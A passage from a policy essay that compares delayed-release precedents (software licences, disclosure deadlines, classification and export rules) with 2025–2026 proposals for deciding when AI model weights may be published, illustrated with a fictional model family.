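The Business Source License similarly lets people read the code but restricts how they use it. This works because the owner is worried about companies, which can be sued. It wouldn't work against a criminal. If someone patented a better way to make a poison, law-abiding chemical firms couldn't sell it without permission, but a poisoner could still follow the instructions in the patent. A model licence that bans harmful use has the same weakness.

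Governments have a separate patent procedure for dangerous inventions. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency decides that publishing an application would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime an order lasts at most a year, but the agency can renew it as often as it finds that the national interest requires. The inventor can claim compensation.

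Some secrecy orders could last for decades, but only if an official renews them every year. A developer that keeps an old model closed usually faces no such review. It can withhold the weights indefinitely without giving a reason, much as a company can keep a recipe as a trade secret instead of patenting it.

### Deadlines for repairing software

Google's Project Zero team looks for unknown security flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It reports each flaw privately to the software's maker and publishes the technical details after 90 days if the maker hasn't repaired it. If the maker releases a repair in time, Project Zero waits 30 days after the release so that users can install it. It may allow 14 extra days for a repair that is nearly ready. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days to repair it.

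Google Project Zero (2019) explains that for more than a decade, Google's researchers had let software makers decide when to publish flaws. Many repairs took over six months, and some flaws were never repaired. Makers became much quicker under the deadlines, and one company responded 40 percent faster than before. By July 2025 the team had handled 2,131 flaws and published only 95 of them without a patch. Google extended the deadline in just ten cases, most involving hardware or flaws attackers were already using. The longest extension gave chip makers 216 days to deal with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws.

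These deadlines are the closest precedent for preparation time, because they tie the delay to how long defenders need. They also show that a firm date can shorten that time by making defenders work faster, which a vague promise to publish "eventually" would not do.

An AI developer could hope for the same effect by announcing when it will publish a model's weights, but the effect would probably be weaker. Project Zero gives one company an exact description of one flaw. A developer that announces a release date tells thousands of software maintainers only that some flaws in their software, which they may not know about, will soon be easier to find. The maintainers would need access to the model, or reports from someone who has used it, before they could start on repairs. Anthropic sent such reports through Project Glasswing, and maintainers still couldn't keep up.

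Even a prompt fix can take a long time to reach users. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, described an "upstream patch gap", in which a chip maker has fixed its software but phone makers haven't yet included the fix in their products. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced each report of a flaw within about a week of making it. The announcement gives no technical details, but it names the product, so companies that depend on it know to expect a fix.

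AI has led some people to question the 90-day deadline. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* (May 2026) sets out the argument that researchers should push for shorter deadlines, because whoever finds a flaw is probably no longer the only person who knows about it. One group of mailing lists for open-source security already permits at most 14 days of secrecy, according to Dahlman's *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). Google Project Zero has kept its 90-day limit. According to its *Reporting Transparency*, it gave Apple until 28 January 2027 to deal with flaws it had reported on 30 October.

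A shorter deadline helps only if maintainers can meet it. The large number of flaws discovered by AI makes deadlines harder to meet and secrecy less useful. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) highlights a proposal to coordinate large-scale patching and invest in automated repair, which would reduce the time defenders need.

### Government secrets

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, the American government automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value once they are more than 25 years old. Agencies can ask to keep some records secret for longer. According to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*, these include the identities of human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, which may be protected for up to 75 years. The order was the first of its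 kind to establish that no record may remain classified indefinitely, according to the White House's *Executive Order*, a summary published with the text.

The order also normally requires an agency that exempts a whole series of files to name a date or event that will end the secrecy. The exception is for files that almost always reveal human sources or key weapon designs, because nobody can predict when disclosing those will become harmless.

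Information about nuclear weapons falls under a stricter rule. Congress created a category called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it, with changes, in the Act of 1954. It covers how to design, make and use nuclear weapons and how to produce the material for them. This information is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it, and Executive Order 13526 does not override the Act. Restricted Data has no expiry date, and the Department of Energy can declassify it only after concluding that publication would not create an undue risk to national defence.

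A 1950s warhead design is obsolete by the standards of the American arsenal, but a country or group with no nuclear weapons could still use it. The Act therefore works like an absolute threshold that takes account of what someone could do with the information, however old the design is.

Permanent secrecy can still fail. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* prepared an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the US government got a court order to stop it. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. Hydrogen bomb design was still legally secret, but blocking one article no longer kept the information from the public.

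### Limits on computer exports

The United States has also restricted sales of powerful computers, because foreign governments could use them to design weapons or break codes. In the 1990s officials measured a computer's power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. An American company needed a licence to export any computer above a set limit. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003) traces how the limit rose. The table shows the main increases for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

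| Date | Limit without a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. Some increase was unavoidable, because by 2001 an ordinary new desktop computer reached 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, at least ten times the 1992 limit for a supercomputer.

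Competition from foreign manufacturers doesn't explain the increases, according to findings by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) concluded that countries of concern couldn't readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, and their main rivals were in Japan, Germany and Britain, which had similar controls. China, Russia and India had built their own machines, but GAO believed these had limited capabilities.

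The government justified the 1996 increase differently. A study it had commissioned from Stanford University concluded that American machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would soon be so common around the world that nobody could control them. The study assumed that about two years after a computer went on open sale, its first owners would start replacing it and the manufacturer would lose track of where it went. GAO found no data or analysis behind the claim that the machines were uncontrollable.

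This is an argument from marginal risk, but the machines that were supposedly already available came largely from the same American companies that wanted to sell more. Officials later relaxed the limits based partly on what manufacturers said about their next mass-produced processors, before anyone had sold them. An AI developer would be reasoning similarly if it justified a release by pointing to its own earlier open models, or to a rival model that had been announced but not published.

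The argument also distracted from what the computers could do. The government asked the Stanford team to assess how countries of concern might use them for military purposes, but the team said it lacked the data. The Department of Energy finished a study of the nuclear risks in June 1998, two and a half years after the limit rose. It concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions. A new nuclear state could design simple weapons on personal computers, so even the 1992 limit would have done little to prevent that.

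Later increases had the same weakness. The law required the president to report to Congress on the military uses of computers at each new limit and how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that that year's reports covered only some of the uses and did not explain their effect on security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the case for the 2002 increase, from 85,000 to 190,000, also focused on availability.

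By then the limits also had a technical problem, because engineers could link many small computers into a cluster that worked on one task. GAO reports that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Clusters were harder to operate, but laboratories in China and India had the expertise. A limit on individual machines did not limit how much computing power a country could assemble. Someone could get around a limit on individual AI models in the same way, by combining several open models that are each harmless enough to pass a test alone.

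### One model under each rule

The table sets out what each practice releases and when.

| Practice | Trigger for release | Delay | What the owner or government keeps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| id Software's engines | Launch of the next engine | About 4 to 7 years | Game art, levels and other companies' code |
| Business Source License | Date in the licence | At most 4 years | Trademarks |
| Functional Source License | Date in the licence | 2 years | No part of the licensed code |
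| Patents | Time since filing | 18 months to read, 20 years to use freely | Inventions under secrecy orders |
| Project Zero | Deadline or repair | 90 days, or up to 120 with a repair | Very little |
| Classified records | Age | 25 years, or up to 75 | In principle, nothing |
| Restricted Data | Finding that release is safe enough | No set period | Anything still too risky |
| Computer exports | Decision that machines are widely available | No set period | Machines above the current limit |

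The precedent a developer chooses can determine whether it releases a dangerous model. For example, a hypothetical two-year-old model, Heron 1, can guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen. Under the Functional Source License's two-year rule, its developer would publish it today. The delay would have protected sales of newer Heron models, but it was not designed to make pathogens harder to produce.

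Under a repair deadline, the model's maker would first estimate how long it would take to set up checks on DNA orders and build other defences, which could be several years. It would then choose a release date that puts pressure on governments and suppliers but gives them reasonable time to finish. Project Zero publishes even if the software maker misses its deadline, but releasing a model on schedule without these defences would be reckless. An unrepaired flaw in a phone usually affects that phone's users for a few more weeks, whereas a pathogen could spread to people who had no part in the delay.

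If the maker followed the export rule, it would publish Heron 1 once equally capable models were easy to get, which might be tomorrow if a rival released one. Under the rule for Restricted Data, it would keep Heron 1 closed until someone could show that releasing it no longer created an undue risk, even if that took fifty years.

Other industries open their old technology after two years, a delay they chose for software whose danger stayed about the same over time. A developer therefore can't defend the release of Heron 1 by citing their practice.

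### Where the comparisons fail

Anyone with suitable hardware, which can be expensive for the largest models, can start using a published model the day they download it. Doom's code, by contrast, ran only on Linux at first, and players still had to supply the game data. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unrepaired flaws barely helps attackers, because a report usually covers only one of several flaws they need, and turning it into a working attack takes a lot of skill. Someone with the design of a nuclear weapon still has to obtain enriched uranium or plutonium. A published model can also supply some of the skill that a reader of a technical document would need. In 2026, for example, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

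Models, like old software, can also gain new abilities after release. In his note, Carmack suggested that people add new weapons, internet play and support for graphics cards to Doom, and volunteers later built whole games such as *OpenArena* on id's engines. But programmers had to write those improvements, and the result was a better game. Someone who retrains a model can make it better at hacking without knowing how to write an attack, especially with training examples from a newer model.

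Deciding whether to release a model is harder than deciding whether to declassify a document. An official can read every page of a document before releasing it, and the words will be the same in ten years. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so testers can only try a sample of tasks, using the methods available at the time.

The lengths of these delays don't suit AI models either, because the models age so quickly. A developer that copied the Business Source License's four years would, in December 2026, be publishing models from December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, which would interest mainly researchers. Even two years is a long time when the best performance has typically reached gaming computers within a year. Project Zero's 90 days is short for a software repair, but it is longer than the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models on a general index.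 A delay of that length can therefore cover the whole period in which only closed models have a particular ability.

Counting the delay in generations doesn't solve this problem. id Software's shortest wait before releasing a game's source code was about fifty times as long as the 28 days Meta took to replace Muse Spark 1.2.

A model also doesn't become harmless as quickly as it becomes obsolete. Most plans, codes and negotiating positions have lost their importance by the time the 25-year rule for government records applies, but the government made exceptions for weapon designs because it couldn't count on 25 years being enough.

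## Proposed rules for when a model may be opened

There is no widely accepted rule for which models a developer may release openly, but several companies and researchers proposed rules in 2025 and 2026. Different proposals base the decision on how far a model is behind the best ones, what it can do, how it scores on a test, or what happens when a smaller group gets it first. None sets a fixed waiting period like those in software licences.

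### The dispute of July 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed in early June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop secret tests of models' hacking ability and set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency has the final say on which models qualify, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the review is voluntary and that the order rules out mandatory licensing.

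But the government had stronger tools. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, it used an export-control order that month to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

Officials could do this because the companies controlled access to their models. Officials had no similar way to stop people from using a Chinese model whose weights were already public. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models held to the same standards as American ones, although detailed standards for American models did not exist yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about powerful open models. David Sacks, who advises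 Trump on AI, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting large companies from competitors.

### A ceiling on capability

On 12 July, Lambert (2026) predicted in *6 months to live for open models* that the government would ban or indefinitely delay any open model meaningfully above the level of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He expected an open model to pass that level within six months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in less than four. He based his prediction of a ban on reports of White House discussions, since no official text existed, and thought a rule would probably cover only Chinese models and government use.

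A ceiling is easy to understand, but someone has to decide when to raise it. Lambert expected the government to raise it more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed developers lobby more effectively. Raising it slowly makes sense if the ceiling exists to stop a dangerous ability from spreading, because the ability stays dangerous until defences improve. But a ceiling on general ability would also block models that are merely good at office work, and that reason for delay doesn't apply to them.

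On 24 July, a group of 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), an open letter against such restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models* (Combs, 2026). Microsoft, IBM, Meta and Mistral also signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were not among the original signatories.

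The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, because defenders need models as good as the attackers' and because outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since someone can break into those too. Lambert similarly notes that outsiders got unauthorised access to Claude Mythos while Anthropic was still limiting it to a small private test. Unlike a developer that has published its weights, Anthropic could cut those users off.

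The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". That works for a product its maker can recall, but a published model can't be recalled. If it contributes to an attack, a new rule can restrict only later models. The signatories are close to Anthropic's position if a laboratory test is enough to demonstrate harm, but far from it if people have to be hurt first.

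A few days later, Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights. He agreed that open models help competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as his main counterexample. He asked instead for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

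Lambert had already objected to Anthropic's campaign on distillation. In his view, acting on it would mean banning nearly all Chinese open models in the United States, which would protect Anthropic's sales. Nvidia has a commercial interest on the other side, since it sells the chips that people use to run open models.

### Tests before release

Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that the United States set up a standards body for AI. He based the idea on FINRA, a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and call any model that scores above certain thresholds "Frontier-class". Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy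 it in the American market.

The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't tune their models to them. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent experts to hold most of its board seats and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. He warned that within 18 months open models could have today's hacking abilities and pose much worse biological and nuclear threats.

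Thirty days is enough to run automated tests and probably to fine-tune an open model for misuse, though Hassabis does not list adversarial fine-tuning among the tests. It is too short for a laboratory trial with novices. Officials would learn from the review what a model can do, but even well-run software takes about six weeks to repair and update, so most defenders would still be doing that work when the model was released.

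Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and update the benchmarks, perhaps every quarter, as AI improves. An old model could then lose its frontier status while remaining just as dangerous. Whether a model is exempt would therefore depend partly on how far it lags behind the best ones, even though the tests measure abilities. He also doesn't mention reviewing a model again if it passed as a closed product and its developer later publishes the weights.

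Anthropic wants the same testing to apply to open and closed models, and Amodei argues that the results should show whether open models are riskier. An open model tested with its developer's safeguards on may pass because of refusals that a downloader can remove, but testing every model with safeguards off may fail a closed product that is reasonably safe as sold. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, was above the company's own risk threshold without safeguards and below it with them. A fair comparison would test what someone misusing each model could get from it, by fine-tuning the open one and attacking the closed one through its interface.

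Amodei has called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. Axios reports that Anthropic has also backed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Repeated testing is useful for open models because people keep finding ways to improve old weights. But if a later test found a new danger in a model already released, the developer could do little more than warn people.

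### Wider access in stages

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines proposes widening access to a model only as evidence supports it. The developer could first host the model on its own servers for a few users, then for the public under monitoring. It could let vetted defenders fine-tune the hosted model to build protective tools, and let vetted researchers study its internal workings. It would publish the weights last, if at all. A model that is too risky to publish now might become safe to publish once defences improve.

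The company tried part of this approach on Inkling. It ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access, including FAR.AI to test for weapons and hacking risks and Apollo Research to test for scheming and sabotage. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. These checks go further than comparing test scores with those of existing open models.

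The proposal doesn't yet specify what evidence justifies moving to the next stage, what should stop a release, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Thinking Machines acknowledges these gaps and plans to publish more detailed criteria. Until it does, two companies could follow the same stages and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Thinking Machines also sells hosted fine-tuning, so it can earn money from a model that stays at a middle stage.

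Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, suggest sorting models into tiers by risk. Most models could still be open to everyone. If a model is above a safety threshold but useful to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Other researchers could run experiments on a model in a sandbox without receiving a copy. Some models might never be safe enough for any tier.

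Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons because international standards bodies work too slowly. Developers would then share one set of thresholds instead of each choosing its own. The restricted downloads are the weakest part of the plan because someone can leak the weights, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. A sandbox avoids that risk, though researchers who need to retrain a model freely may find it too limiting.

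### What governments have decided

On 4 August 2026 the White House described its review framework to AI companies in a private meeting. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for the *Wall Street Journal* that under the framework the government asks to review only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts open models from American companies. The Chinese news site Guancha, citing Bloomberg, reported that Chinese open models are also exempt (*硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试*, 2026).

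An argument for this is that if open models always trail closed ones, officials will have examined each new ability in a closed model months before anyone can download a model that has it. But those tests don't show whether a particular open model has the ability, or how dangerous the model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. The framework also focuses on models that a developer can still patch or withdraw. American officials can test an open model without its developer's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but by then it is too late to prevent the release.

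The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials at the meeting said they were considering adding open models. The government has kept the framework secret, so a developer can't know what level of ability would bring its open model under review. A Democratic congresswoman and a policy expert at the free-market Abundance Institute criticised the secrecy. Later that month the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, and Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, pointed out that it omitted open-weight AI.

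On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check their controls, hire outside auditors, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes the accord and lists no provision on publishing weights. The accord still covers Meta and Nvidia, which both publish models. They can check those models during training, but they can't monitor copies on other people's computers. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible future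 laws.

In July, Lambert hoped that an American company would publish a strong open model so that the debate would no longer be only about China. He had little faith in Meta, but it published Muse Spark Open in October, and Reflection and Amazon also released large models that autumn.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it doesn't list which models a developer may publish. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, so it concentrates on safeguards before release and on warning people who build on the models.

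### Three models under each rule

Suppose the maker of the fictional Heron models wants to publish three of them. Heron 2 Small was trained using the current flagship. Heron 1 is the former flagship, now two years old, and can help an untrained person make a pathogen. Heron Twin is new and exactly as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can already download.

| Rule | Heron 2 Small | Heron 1 | Heron Twin | Who enforces it |
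|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling near GPT-5.5 | Allowed | Allowed, if the ceiling measures general ability | Blocked | US government |
| Hassabis's standards body | Exempt, unless it reaches the frontier scores | Exempt | Allowed if it passes | The body, later through access to the US market |
| Anthropic's mandatory tests | Tested if capable enough | Blocked, if old models count as capable enough to test | Allowed if it passes | A government agency |
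| Thinking Machines' stages | Allowed if a fine-tuned copy adds little risk | Held at an earlier stage | Probably allowed | The developer |
| Centre for Future Generations' tiers | Allowed if below the thresholds | Approved researchers at most | Depends on its tier | Developers, using thresholds from safety institutes |
| Open letter | Allowed | Unclear; depends on what counts as demonstrated harm | Allowed | Nobody before release |
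| US framework of August 2026 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Nobody |

The ceiling gives the worst results. It lets the company publish Heron 1, which could help start an epidemic, and blocks Heron Twin, which adds almost nothing to what people can already download. A separate ceiling for biology would block Heron 1, but the government would then have to test models, including old ones, for their ability in biology.

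Heron 2 Small is below most of the proposed cutoffs, so its maker could publish it without checking which of the flagship's dangerous skills it had inherited. Meta's own framework would have allowed Muse Glimmer to be published without that check. To cover such models, a rule has to require at least a short test of any model distilled from a flagship that was above a danger threshold.

The proposed rules differ on Heron Twin because only some of them consider what is already available. Thinking Machines' rule does, and would probably allow the release. Anthropic's tests would block it if the model proved dangerous, even though attackers could use Kimi instead. Blocking the release would deprive customers of an American alternative and protect few people in the short run, but developers could no longer justify each release by pointing to someone else's.

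### Developers who don't comply

If Moonshot ignored an American ceiling, the government could forbid American companies to use or host its model. Lambert and Amodei disagree about much else, but both think such a ban would do little to prevent misuse. Lambert points out that an attacker could still get the weights as long as China allowed them, and Amodei says attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The ban would hurt law-abiding users. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

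The body Hassabis proposes could keep a foreign developer out of the American market. That would matter to a company that sells access to its model there, but much less to one that only gives away the weights. The staged and tiered proposals have no penalty for a foreign company that ignores them. Under Thinking Machines' approach, the foreign company's model would even make the next release easier to justify.

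Anthropic accepts that testing would work only if it were global and the Chinese government took part. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would also suffer from an attack. He also favours chip controls, partly because they would make it harder to train dangerous models beyond the reach of American law. Lambert, too, thinks only a global agreement could cap open models, and that countries are far from reaching one. In October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

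China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the measures dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and paid less attention to testing for unexpected abilities. They also wondered whether Beijing might restrict open releases to protect its strategic interests. Moonshot was still publishing its best model in November 2026. Chinese developers have shown some caution, at least partly on their own initiative. For example, Zhipu gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3, and Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro.
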